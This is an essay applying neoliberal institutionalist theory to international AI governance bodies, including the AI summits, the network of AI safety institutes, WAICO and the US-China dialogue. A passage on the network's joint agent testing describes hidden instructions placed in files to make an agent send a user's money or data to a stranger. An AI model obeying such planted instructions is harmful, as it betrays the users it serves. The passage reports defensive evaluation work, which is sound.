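# How International Institutions Could Help States Cooperate on AI: The Neoliberal Institutionalist Account

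## The theory and the AI institutions it is applied to

Neoliberal institutionalism is the international relations theory that even purely self-interested states will build international institutions, because institutions make agreements easier to reach and keep. The name has nothing to do with free-market economic policy. The main statements of the theory are an article and a book by the American political scientist Robert Keohane, *The Demand for International Regimes* (1982) and *After Hegemony* (1984). Keohane wrote about trade, money and oil. Governments have since set up many international bodies for artificial intelligence, most of them after 2022, and the theory offers an account of how they might be useful.

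The theory addresses the difficulty states have in cooperating even when they share an interest. Suppose two governments both fear a hurried race to build more powerful AI systems, and each would rather both slow down than both hurry. They may still fail to agree, or may sign an agreement and break it, because no court or police force above them can make either keep its word. Mistrust makes this worse. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) point out in *Global AI governance* that governments see AI as a source of both economic and military advantage. In 2023 a Chinese delegate told the UN Security Council that American export controls on computer chips were damaging the prospects for cooperation.

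### Anarchy, cooperation and regimes

Scholars of international relations use "anarchy" to mean the absence of any authority above states that can enforce agreements. It does not mean chaos, since states under anarchy trade, sign treaties and mostly keep them.

Cooperation also has a narrower meaning in this theory than in ordinary speech. Keohane distinguishes it from harmony, where governments' policies already suit one another even though each government considers only itself. Governments cooperate when they adjust their policies to one another, so that each comes to see the other's conduct as helping its own aims. Cooperation therefore requires a conflict, or at least the prospect of one. If two countries had each already decided to test AI models for hacking ability, a joint declaration in favour of such tests would be an example of harmony. They would be cooperating if one delayed a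 model's release at the other's request and got something in return.

"Institution" is the broadest term. *Theories of International Regimes* (Haggard and Simmons 1987) applies it wherever expectations and patterns of behaviour converge, so even the unwritten balance of power counts. An international regime is more specific. It consists of the principles, norms, rules and decision procedures around which states' expectations converge on one issue. In the nuclear non-proliferation regime, one of Keohane's examples, the principle is that the spread of nuclear weapons is dangerous, and the norm is that members should not contribute to it. Rules set out specific rights and duties, and decision procedures determine how members apply and change the rules. A regime may include an organisation with a building and staff. Governments can also cooperate without a regime, as the rich countries did when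 they agreed a package of economic measures at their 1978 Bonn summit.

Keohane places the core of a regime at the middle level of this hierarchy, in injunctions specific enough for observers to identify violations and important enough for those violations to matter. Much of what governments have agreed on AI is at a higher, more general level. For example, all G20 members endorse fairness in AI, but Roberts and colleagues note that the EU took this to mean bans on facial recognition, while China permits systems that recognise people's ethnicity in the name of social stability. Because the principle is broad enough to allow both policies, neither side can use it to accuse the other of a violation.

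### The prisoner's dilemma

The standard model of the enforcement problem is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by defecting whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both cooperated. In the original story, a prosecutor questions two partners in crime separately and offers each a deal for confessing. Here, two states, A and B, each choose whether to hold back on a risky AI project or race ahead. The numbers are payoffs, with A's first, and higher is better.

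| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A state receives 5 (the temptation) if it races while the other holds back, 3 (the reward) if both hold back, 1 (the punishment) if both race, and 0 (the sucker's payoff) if it holds back alone. Keohane uses 4, 3, 2 and 1. Other figures would also work if they kept this order and the reward exceeded the average of the temptation and the sucker's payoff, as 3 exceeds 2.5 here. If the reward did not exceed that average, the two states could do at least as well by taking turns exploiting each other.

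If B holds back, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for A in both cases, so A does not need to guess what B will do. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 1 each, although they would have gotten 3 each if both had held back.

A promise made beforehand doesn't change these payoffs, but a fine would. Suppose a court could take *f* points from any state that raced. Racing against a partner who holds back would then bring 5 − *f*, which is worse than 3 once *f* exceeds 2. Racing against a racer would bring 1 − *f*, which is worse than 0 once *f* exceeds 1. Any fine above 2 therefore makes restraint the better choice whatever the other side does. Contract law works roughly like this inside a country, but under anarchy there is no such court, so something else would have to change the payoffs. In Keohane's example,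 two prisoners both belong to the Mafia, and each stays silent because he expects to be killed if he confesses, without any involvement by the state. The payoffs could also change, less drastically, if the same players expect to meet again.

The model's weakness is that the analyst has to choose the payoffs. Haggard and Simmons warn that deciding which game the players are in may be as hard as solving it, and that analysts are tempted to fill in the payoffs once they know the outcome. Real choices also come in degrees. For AI, the ranking of the two middle payoffs, mutual restraint and a race, matters most. A government confident of winning might prefer a race over mutual restraint. The game would then no longer be a prisoner's dilemma, and the states would not be missing any joint gain. Keohane says explicitly that his theory applies only where states have enough common or complementary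 interests for an agreement to benefit every essential member, so it would not cover this case.

### Why states would want regimes

Governments with such interests could negotiate each agreement as the need arose, without first building a regime. Keohane's explanation of why they would still want one starts from a result by the economist Ronald Coase.

Soot from a paint factory lands on washing hung in a laundry's yard. Drying the washing indoors would cost the laundry $20,000, and stopping the soot would cost the factory $10,000. Coase argued that the two could solve the problem by bargaining, without a law forcing the factory to clean up. If the factory has every right to pollute, the laundry can offer it $15,000 to stop. The factory comes out $5,000 ahead, and the laundry saves $5,000. The law affects who pays, but the parties reach the efficient outcome whichever side it favors.

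Coase's result depends on a legal framework that settles who is liable, perfect information, and bargaining that takes no money or effort. World politics has none of these, so the theorem alone does not show that states can cooperate without a government above them. Keohane instead inverts the theorem, treating each missing condition as something an institution could at least partly provide. If all the conditions held, governments could make every agreement as the need arose, and regimes would be useless.

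Regimes do little to establish legal liability, since sovereign states can overturn rules they have accepted. They do more to reduce transaction costs, which are the costs of finding partners and of negotiating, monitoring and enforcing an agreement. In the 1982 article, Keohane expects regimes only where separate deals cost more than the same deals inside a framework plus the cost of the framework. In symbols that are not Keohane's, suppose *n* deals cost *a* each without a regime and *r* each within one, and the regime costs *F* to build. The regime is worth building when *na* > *F* + *nr*, that is, when *n* > *F*/(*a* − *r*). If *F* is 10, *a* is 3 and *r* is 1, the regime is worth building only for more than five deals. Demand for regimes should therefore rise with what Keohane calls issue density, the number and importance of issues that arise within a field and affect one another.

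Roberts and colleagues describe AI as a set of loosely connected problems, although it can look like a dense field because it touches chips, weapons, research and company law. They see little need to coordinate talks on autonomous weapons with technical standards for managing business risk. If they are right, the argument from density supports several modest regimes better than one large one.

Keohane thinks the most important thing regimes do is provide information, and he draws on George Akerlof's analysis of the used-car market. Sellers know which cars are bad but buyers do not, so buyers offer less for every car. Owners of good cars then decline to sell, and sales that would have benefited both sides never happen. A government that sincerely offers to restrain its AI developers is like the owner of a good car. Its rival cannot see inside the laboratories, so it doubts the offer. Dealers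 with a reputation to protect reduce the problem in the used-car market, and regimes can reduce it between governments by monitoring their members' conduct.

Six functions follow from all this:

- A standing forum with settled procedures lowers the transaction costs of each new agreement.
- A shared rule or definition can serve as a focal point, a solution that parties settle on because each expects the others to expect it.
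- Regular meetings lengthen the shadow of the future, the weight that expected later dealings carry in a decision to cooperate now.
- Monitoring and reporting give members better information about one another, and spread it more evenly.
- Agreed standards of what counts as a concession or a breach make reciprocity possible, both as a direct exchange and as looser give and take over the years.
- A record of who kept which commitment gives each government a reputation, and others will set their terms accordingly.

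Keohane assumes, as the rival school of realism does, that states are egoistic and act under anarchy. He adopts these premises on purpose, because critics had accused earlier writers on institutions of relying on unstated idealistic assumptions. He argues that the premises do not support realism's conclusion that cooperation will be rare and fragile. John Mearsheimer and other realists replied that states also worry about who gains more. Keohane accepts that the most powerful members will largely shape a regime, and that a regime can be bad for the world. Cartels, for example, are regimes that exist to benefit their members at outsiders' expense.

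The argument explains why states want regimes better than it explains how regimes get created. Keohane expects a government to organise a regime only if it will gain more from the regime than it puts into organising it. An older theory held that creating a regime required one dominant state. Keohane replied that a regime, once built, can outlast its founder's dominance.

### What a functional argument leaves open

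This kind of explanation accounts for an institution by its useful effects, which Keohane knew was a risky way to argue. An institution may be useful but exist for another reason. Keohane remarks that private property helps people coordinate under capitalism, but that this does not refute Marx or Rousseau, who thought people invented it to exploit others. A different institution might also have done the same job better. And useful institutions often fail to appear, for the reasons the prisoner's dilemma illustrates.

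In a competitive market, bankruptcy eliminates firms that do not work. States rarely disappear, so no comparable process eliminates their ineffective arrangements. Explaining an institution by its effects therefore requires showing that governments expected those effects and built the institution to get them. Evidence about the founders' intentions can support or undermine such an explanation.

Haggard and Simmons add that regimes are also places where states exercise power. A Marxist can describe the World Bank as an instrument of Northern control, a liberal can describe it as a remedy for capital market failures, and both will cite what the Bank does as evidence. China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), founded in July 2026, can also be read in two ways, both compatible with its founding agreement. President Xi Jinping presented it as an answer to the call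 of the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), which relays the Chinese business outlet Caixin, describes it as part of a push to shape technology governance outside the UN system.

So the existence of a regime proves little about why states acted as they did. Haggard and Simmons would want evidence that states were motivated by benefits that only the regime provided, or that it provided most efficiently, or by concern about their reputation under its rules.

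### Telling a function from a signal

This gives a workable test for AI bodies. A body performs a function if its forum, rules or information lead a government or company to do something it would not otherwise have done, or to do it sooner or more cheaply. The evidence would be a task or commitment specific enough for an outsider to check, a change in conduct, and some sign that the two are linked, such as a regulator copying a definition or a ministry acting on a shared test result.

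Compliance means behaviour that matches a commitment, whether or not the commitment caused it, so compliance alone does not show that an institution has had an effect. A company that already publishes a safety policy and then signs a code committing it to publish one complies from the first day, although the code has changed nothing. An institution can have an effect without legal force. Roberts and colleagues credit the international standards bodies with real progress, although their standards are voluntary, because consistent rules help companies grow across markets.

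A body merely signals if its statements require no sacrifice and bind no one, and its members behave as they did before. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI comes close to this. All 193 member states adopted it, but Roberts and colleagues report that by early 2023 fewer than a quarter had worked with UNESCO on the policy tools that were supposed to follow, and that the rest suffered no consequences. The pattern is older than AI. Keohane quotes Susan Strange's complaint that soft words in the trade organisations of the 1970s coexisted with hard deeds by national governments.

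Some signals do carry information, though. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, recalls Allan Dafoe's hope in 2019 that multilateral organisations would let states signal a sincere commitment to shared and beneficial AI. Such a signal helps if it requires a sacrifice that an insincere government would not have been willing to make. It then counts as a function, since a rival learns something it could not otherwise have known.

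### The bodies

Roberts and colleagues described the AI institutions of early 2024 as a weak regime complex, meaning a set of overlapping institutions on the same issue with no hierarchy and few working links among them. The G7's Hiroshima process drew on work by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, but such borrowing was unusual. The two newest institutions date from 2026.

One is WAICO. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). China Economic Review names Russia, Indonesia, Brazil, Pakistan and Ethiopia among the founders, and reports that Xi promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years. Of the founders it names, only China builds AI systems near the frontier. Keohane foresaw that weak states, which have much to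 gain and little to give, would be the keenest to join schemes for sharing research, and that such schemes would fail without strong states. WAICO may well spread access to AI, but it is hard to see how it could restrain a race between powers if China's main rival is not a member.

The other is the dialogue between the United States and China. It grew out of trade talks that already covered AI, as China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported on 21 September. During Xi's state visit later that week, the two sides agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the text each government published. The two nearly match, except that the White House writes "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI,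 and puts the next exchange "by" November where the Chinese text has "in" November. As of 17 November, the talks had not yet taken place. Public statements did not yet say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*. An incident channel fits Keohane's account of information well, but it has no effect until someone uses it.

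The table also includes the International Network of AI Safety Institutes ("the Network"), which links government bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

| Body | Date and form | What would show that it performs a function |
|---|---|---|
| AI summits | Since November 2023 (Bletchley Park, then Seoul, Paris and New Delhi); voluntary declarations | Governments or companies carry out a specific pledge that they would not have made elsewhere |
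| The Network | 2024; government testing bodies | Members adopt each other's test methods or act on shared results |
| G7 Hiroshima code | October 2023; voluntary code for developers of advanced AI | Companies disclose or change something because the code asks for it |
| OECD | AI principles of 2019; non-binding | Lawmakers in different countries build on the same definitions |
| UN panel and dialogue | August 2025, by General Assembly resolution; a scientific panel and a forum for all member states | Rival governments rely on the panel's findings when they negotiate |
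| Council of Europe convention | Draft of December 2023, open for signature since September 2024; binding on states that ratify | A state changes its law in order to ratify |
| WAICO | July 2026; intergovernmental organisation in Shanghai | Members gain access to AI, or settle common rules, that they could not have had through bilateral deals |
| US-China dialogue | September 2026; bilateral talks and an incident channel | One side reports an incident and the other changes what it does |

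## How standing forums lower the cost of reaching agreement

Governments will skip an agreement that would benefit both sides if reaching it takes more work than it is worth. Suppose Canada's AI safety institute wants Japan's to test a new model in Japanese, and is willing to test the same model in French in return. The Canadians first have to find out which office in Tokyo can agree to this and whether it is interested. Then someone has to draft terms covering the model version, the computing bill and who may see the results, and the two sides have to bargain over them. Afterwards, each side has to check that the other ran the tests as promised.

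A standing forum makes all of these steps easier. Members already know whom to call, and they can use the last agreement as a draft for the next one. Bargaining gets easier partly because members negotiate several matters at once. Keohane noted that a government that gains little from one deal can then be compensated in another. Members can also share the work of checking on one another. If ten governments each checked on the other nine, they would make 90 separate checks, whereas one shared report on each member would take only 10.

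Setting up a forum takes negotiation too, because governments have to agree on who belongs, who chairs, how often they meet and what counts as a decision. But they do most of this work once, and it saves them effort on every later agreement.

### A worked example

The Network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Ten members form 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each pair has one possible deal, which is worth 2 to the pair but costs 3 to arrange from scratch. Every deal would lose 1, so the members sign none.

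Now suppose a forum costs 20 to build and lowers the cost of each deal to 1. The 45 deals are worth 90, and building the forum and arranging the deals costs 65, so the net gain is 25. In general, if each deal is worth *v* and costs *r* to arrange inside the forum, *n* deals justify a forum costing *F* when *n*(*v* − *r*) > *F*. In this example, that requires more than 20 deals. Seven members, with 21 pairs, would gain only 1, and six members, with 15 pairs, would lose 5.

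Keohane's condition compares the cost of making deals inside and outside a regime, for deals that governments would make either way. In this example, all of the forum's value comes from deals that would not otherwise exist. That value is hard to observe because nobody records the agreements that governments never negotiate.

The example also shows why forums can fail to appear even when their benefits would exceed their cost. If the two sides of each deal split its gain evenly, each member gets 0.5 from each of its nine deals, or 4.5 in total, so no member would put up the 20 alone. If all ten share the building cost equally, each contributes 2 and ends up 2.5 ahead, but they have to agree on this arrangement without the forum's help.

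Two of the assumptions favor the forum. Some pairs of states will have nothing worth trading, and ten states can find it harder to decide than two. If the forum needs everyone's consent, one reluctant member can hold up the other nine, and an agreement there may be harder to reach than a bilateral one.

### What the Network's members do together

The Network's main shared activity has been joint testing, in which several institutes test the same AI models and compare their methods. The pilot took place in October and November 2024, just before the founding meeting in San Francisco. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes how the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. Their technical staff met every week. The institutes chose two easy, widely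 used tests, on grade-school maths and reading comprehension, because they wanted to learn about working together rather than about the model.

| Institute | Maths problems (% correct) | Reading comprehension (F1 score) |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, later corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 |

Singapore's first score on the maths problems was 6.5 points below the American one, although both teams had given the model the same eight worked examples. The three institutes shared their code and output logs and went through the transcripts together. The gap came from differences in how their software extracted the final answer and in how much text it let the model write. Once they aligned these settings, Singapore's score rose to 96.2.

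The gap in reading comprehension had a different cause. The American team had spent extra time on its prompts and had the model reason step by step, while the other two teams gave basic instructions. Neither approach is a mistake. The American team's approach comes closer to measuring the model's best performance, while the other teams' comes closer to measuring its performance with ordinary instructions.

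These differences make agreement harder to reach. If two governments had promised to accept each other's test results, a 6.5-point gap on a simple maths test would have looked like incompetence or bad faith. Finding the cause required code, logs and staff from both sides, and two governments meeting for the first time would have had to negotiate access to them.

The American institute also tested the model in fourteen languages and found that it did much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili than in English. The members concluded that native speakers would make such tests fairer, and their next exercise was about languages. The full report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), studies nine languages separately, including Cantonese and Telugu, and covers both how well safeguards worked and how good the models' refusals were. The Singapore AI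 Safety Institute's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* reports that grading was partly subjective even with detailed guides, and that shared testing infrastructure made the joint work more efficient.

The members then turned to AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two strands of this work, one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, led by Singapore, and one on cybersecurity, led by the UK. For the first strand, the institutes assembled 158 tasks, mostly adapted from public datasets. Some were openly harmful requests, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent requests, but a file the agent had to open contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money or data to a stranger. The tools were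 simulated, so no real money could move. The institutes gave the tasks to two models, and two other models graded the results alongside human annotators.

Nine members divided this work. Institutes translated the tasks into eight languages besides English and supplied native speakers to check and grade them. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks. Singapore ran the main tests on its own platform, Moonshot, and gave the others guides for grading, while France and South Korea ran variations. Translating the tasks was fairly straightforward, but the members had to discuss which parts of the tools' code to translate, and decided to follow the coding habits of each language's speakers where possible. They carried over much of the rest from the language exercise, which is how a forum ought to save money in Keohane's account. An institute starting alone would have had to find its own graders for Farsi,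 Kiswahili, Korean and the other languages.

A forum can lower costs for every member without giving them equal control. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, coded the part each of the ten members played in the three exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya, the only African member, moved from annotating results to designing tasks, but the published record doesn't show it running a model in any of the exercises. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the tests in the cybersecurity strand, as the European Commission reported in *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025), but others had designed those tests. Adan and colleagues worry that an institute can contribute a good deal and still be unable to repeat the evaluation by itself. In terms of transaction costs, this is just specialisation,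 and it saves money, but it also means that a member like Kenya would lose more than Singapore if the forum closed.

### The best-practice document

In July 2026, the members completed their first joint guidance, coinciding with a meeting in Seoul. Work on it began in December 2025 at a San Diego meeting hosted by the American member, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The members reached a preliminary consensus, listed open questions, and planned to continue at the India summit in February. They then divided some of the questions among themselves, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Singapore wrote about testing whole AI systems instead of models alone, Canada about how much evaluators should disclose, and France about what to test first when money is short.

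*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is guidance for third-party evaluators, the outside firms and bodies that test models for companies and governments. It covers tests that software can grade, and advises evaluators to decide what they want to measure before choosing a test, check that the test measures it, and record any changes they make. When they compare models, they should always score the outputs the same way, but they may vary the prompts to find out the most a model can do. That distinction would have helped in the pilot, where one gap came from processing the outputs differently and the other from prompting differently.

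The document doesn't cover how to interpret results, how to attack a model's safeguards or how to measure a model's tendency to misbehave. It also leaves out agents, although the members had already run a joint exercise on them, and refers readers to other publications. UK AISI names agents as a priority for the next round of guidance. Twenty months after the Network's founding, then, its members had agreed on the more settled part of the subject. This fits the theory well enough. A forum makes bargaining easier but can't remove a disagreement, so members should agree first where they disagree least.

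The guidance builds on a draft by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency, and the other nine members could have adopted that draft without a forum. NIST (2026) remarked that the San Diego consensus reflected many of CAISI's own efforts and that CAISI would keep advocating for US interests in the Network, which is how Keohane expects a powerful member to behave. The forum's own contribution was probably to get ten governments to rework and endorse the American draft together, with additions such as more advice on getting a model to perform at its best. The Australian government's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) presented the guidance to Australian readers within the month. Publication does not show that evaluators use the guidance, and better evidence would be an evaluator who changed a test because of it.

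The Network's finances are harder to assess. Delegates at the founding meeting pledged $11 million, according to the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Celebrates the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), but for research on safeguards against fraud and non-consensual deepfakes, not for running the Network. Members visibly spend staff time, such as on the weekly calls during the pilot, and save work by reusing tests and sharing graders and a common platform. The Network does perform a function if the standard is whether members adopt each other's methods. There is less evidence that they act on shared results, partly because the pilot and the agent exercise deliberately put methods ahead of findings about particular models.

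The savings also stop at the edge of the membership. None of the 45 pairs includes China.

### A summit series without a secretariat

The AI summits did include China, and with much less formal structure. Each has had a different host, and none has had a permanent secretariat, the small standing staff that keeps the records and prepares the next meeting in most international organisations. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) describes the summits as an improvised sequence.

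The summit agenda changed with each host and grew broader, as Dennis, Clifford and colleagues describe in *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, written in the month before the Paris summit of February 2025. Bletchley Park concentrated on safety. Seoul added innovation and inclusivity, but lasted one day and involved about 30 governments. France invited about 90 countries and planned five tracks, including one on the future of work and culture, with safety inside a track called "trust". Participants at Bletchley had named Seoul and Paris as the next hosts, but weeks before the Paris summit nobody had announced a host for the one after it.

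Improvising is quick, and Dennis and colleagues think the summit series may have saved years compared with building an institution in the traditional way. But each new host has to assemble a team, settle a guest list and decide again what the meeting is for. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each host does 6 units of preparatory work that a secretariat would have carried over from the last summit, and that setting up a permanent structure would take 20. Improvising then takes less work in total through the third summit, at 18 units, but more by the fourth, which was held in New Delhi, at 24.

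Changing the agenda also makes it harder for members to return to unfinished business, which a standing forum normally lets them do without arguing about whether it belongs on the agenda. If each host can redefine the subject, a government that wants a follow-up on an old pledge has to win that argument every time.

Most of the reform proposals would make the summits somewhat more like a permanent forum. Velasco and colleagues examine hosting, the format of a secretariat, the choice of participants, agenda-setting and frequency, and make six recommendations for a more formal structure. Dennis and colleagues wanted the summits to keep to the safety and trustworthiness of advanced AI, since no other international forum dealt only with that. They suggested having a country with leading AI companies co-host with one that has none, choosing hosts two summits ahead, and perhaps continuing to meet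 every six to nine months. They admit that few heads of government can attend that often. A fixed scope also has a drawback, because the wide agenda in Paris was part of what attracted countries without AI companies.

### When there are too many forums

One forum lowers the cost of reaching agreement, but adding others that do the same job for the same members can cancel the savings. In the worked example, a second such forum would cost another 20 and cut the net gain from 25 to 5, and a third would produce a net loss of 15. Forums that handle different business don't have this problem, so the damage depends on how much the forums overlap.

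In spring 2023 Sam Altman and two other founders of OpenAI proposed a single agency for superintelligence, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, soon supported the idea. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicted a regime complex of several institutions instead, and governments built one. *The AI governance regime complex* (Geith 2026) links the rapid growth in the number of these institutions to AI's effects across borders.

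*The Emerging Regime Complex for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the political scientists Johannes Geith, Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg, is the most systematic map of AI institutions and codes more than a hundred of them. As Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, the map shows no hierarchy, a concentration of institutions in Europe and only a weak division of labour. The weak division of labour is worrying for transaction costs because it suggests that many of these bodies do similar things. A large foreign ministry can send someone to all the meetings that matter, but a small one has to choose and may miss the meeting where the text it cares about is agreed.

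Overlap also allows forum shopping, in which a government takes an issue to whichever body is likely to give the answer it wants. According to Dennis and colleagues, China does not regard the G7 or the OECD as legitimate places for global rule-making, and as of early 2025 it considered itself a founding member of only two international forums on AI, the UN and the summits. Each government that moves an issue to a friendlier forum has a good reason to, but governments then argue about where to negotiate before they negotiate anything, which a standing forum is supposed to make unnecessary.

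### WAICO and competitive regime creation

Governments that dislike every available forum can build a new one to challenge the existing forums' rules, instead of trying to change those rules from inside. Julia Morse and Keohane called this competitive regime creation in *Contested Multilateralism* (2014).

Guey and colleagues, most of them at Tsinghua University in Beijing, read WAICO this way in June 2026, when it was still only a proposal. They coded fifteen AI institutions and documents from public texts. One measure was breadth of membership, from 0 for a closed club to 1 for a body open to every state. Another was orientation, calculated as the emphasis on sovereignty, development and openness minus the emphasis on rights and safety. They also gave a point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. Some of the scores were:

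| Institution or document | Orientation | Breadth | Formal structure (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO (as proposed) | +2.0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| BRICS statement on AI | +2.0 | 0.40 | 1 |
| UNESCO recommendation | +1.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| UN panel and dialogue | 0.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| The Network | −1.0 | 0.25 | 3 |
| Council of Europe convention | −1.5 | 0.40 | 4 |
| EU AI Act | −2.0 | 0.33 | 5 |

Only WAICO and a 2023 Chinese declaration combined membership open to all with a strong emphasis on sovereignty and development. None of the eight Western or like-minded cases made development its central purpose, while six of the other seven did. On this reading, WAICO fills a gap that China found.

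The scores were not tested for agreement between coders, and WAICO's come from statements of intent, whereas several of the others come from negotiated legal texts. The index also has three terms on one side and two on the other, so an institution that fully stressed all five themes would score +1, on the sovereignty and development side, when it arguably belongs at 0. A different formula would still be unlikely to put WAICO near the EU AI Act.

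WAICO has since gone from proposal to treaty. Guterres attended the signing in July, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), and eight more countries soon joined the original 29. The agreement provides for a Council to make decisions and a Secretariat to carry them out, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), written for a European project that follows standards policy in China. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, Xinhua reported in *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). China was the first to ratify of what were by then 38 founding members, and WAICO was still preparing to become fully operational, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). It therefore has almost no record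 to judge.

Two of the predictions Guey and colleagues made about WAICO look right so far. They expected its members to be mostly developing countries absent from the Western-led bodies. Of the 37 members that SESEC lists, 34 are in Asia, Africa or Latin America and the Caribbean, and the other three are Belarus, Serbia and Georgia. Guey and colleagues also expected no political test for entry, and WAICO describes itself as open to any state.

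A rival body can still lower transaction costs for its own members. One of WAICO's three priorities is to be a platform that matches supply with demand, so that a ministry looking for an AI system or a training programme can find someone offering it. This is meant to reduce search costs. For a government in Lomé or Vientiane, one office in Shanghai may well replace a dozen separate inquiries. Transaction costs between the camps would rise if two sets of standards develop and companies or governments have to reconcile them. SESEC leaves open whether WAICO's openness will bring real variety or the gradual adoption of standards led by China.

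Guey and colleagues think WAICO is better described as a "caucus with an address" than as a competitor. As a caucus, it would let developing countries prepare a common position to take to the UN. This could make UN bargaining easier, because a few blocs can negotiate faster than 193 separate delegations.

### The case for having many forums

Some scholars see fragmentation as partly a benefit. Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp asked in 2020 whether AI governance should have one central institution, and concluded that fragmentation has drawbacks but also lets competing forums experiment and adapt. Keohane and David Victor had made a related argument in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (2011). Climate change is several problems, each involving different interests and governments, so a loose set of institutions can be more flexible across issues and adapt more easily over time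 than one comprehensive treaty. The same reasoning applies to AI if Roberts and colleagues are right that it is a set of loosely connected problems.

In *Beyond the AI arms race*, Turbov (2026) is even more optimistic, and sees a resilient, distributed system emerging from forums that apply AI to shared problems without requiring uniform regulation. But governments that independently want the same applications are in what Keohane calls harmony, so their agreement is weak evidence about what these forums could do when governments' interests conflict.

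Experiments are also useful only if people compare the results and copy what works. Some of this happens across institutions. Besides the American draft, the Network's guidance refers readers to a Singaporean starter kit for testing applications and to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. However, all three come from within the Network. Good ideas have far fewer ways to pass between the Network and WAICO, since Kenya's government is the only one on both membership lists.

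## How shared reference points help states settle on one rule

Governments that want a common rule can still fail to get one, because several rules would work and each government has to guess which one the others will pick. Once they settle on a rule, they have no reason to cheat. For example, when pilots and control towers on international routes all speak English, none of them gains by switching to another language. But native English speakers benefit more than everyone else, so governments may still have reason to fight over which rule to adopt.

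### Choosing between two acceptable rules

Suppose governments A and B each choose a format for the safety reports that AI companies must file. A's companies already use format X, and B's use format Y. Both governments would rather share either format than use different ones.

| | B picks X | B picks Y |
|---|---|---|
| A picks X | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| A picks Y | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

This is a coordination game. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing was better for A whatever B did, but here A does best by matching B's choice. Both matched outcomes are equilibria, meaning that neither side can gain by changing only its own choice, so either outcome would last without inspectors or fines.

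The trouble comes earlier, if each side has to choose without any hint of what the other will do. Game theorists model this as a third equilibrium, in which both sides randomise. Let *q* be the chance that B picks X. A expects 3*q* from X and 2(1 − *q*) from Y, and will randomise only if these are equal, so *q* = 0.4. By the same reasoning, A picks X with a chance of 0.6. Both pick X 24% of the time (0.6 × 0.4) and both pick Y another 24%, so they match only 48% of the time. Each side expects 1.2 (3 × 0.4), which is less than the 2 it would get by accepting the other's preferred rule.

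Any signal that both states can see solves this problem. If they agree to follow a public coin toss, they always choose the same rule and get 2.5 each on average.

### Where focal points come from

The economist Thomas Schelling noticed that people can often settle on the same choice without communicating. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he described asking people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if they had no way to arrange it beforehand. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Grand Central was a better choice than many other places only because each person expected the other to think of it. The people Schelling asked were in New Haven, Connecticut, whose trains to New York arrive at that station. A focal point like this depends on what people have in common, and the governments in Washington and Beijing may have less in common than the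 people he asked.

Geoffrey Garrett and Barry Weingast argued in 1993 that institutions can construct focal points where none exists. Their example was the European Community's internal market, where member governments wanted freer trade but could have organised it in many ways. In 1979 the European Court of Justice ruled that Germany could not keep out a French blackcurrant liqueur for containing too little alcohol. The European Commission turned the ruling into a general principle, mutual recognition, under which a product lawfully sold in one member state could normally be sold in the others. The governments then built much of their single market programme around this principle. In Garrett and Weingast's account, the court gave mutual recognition enough public authority for each government to expect the others to use it.

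### Krasner's objection

The political scientist Stephen Krasner, in *Global Communications and National Power*, objected that such stories leave out the fight over who gets the better deal. In the game above, both matched outcomes lie on the Pareto frontier, where neither side can gain unless the other loses. A and B agree that they should match but disagree about which matched outcome to choose.

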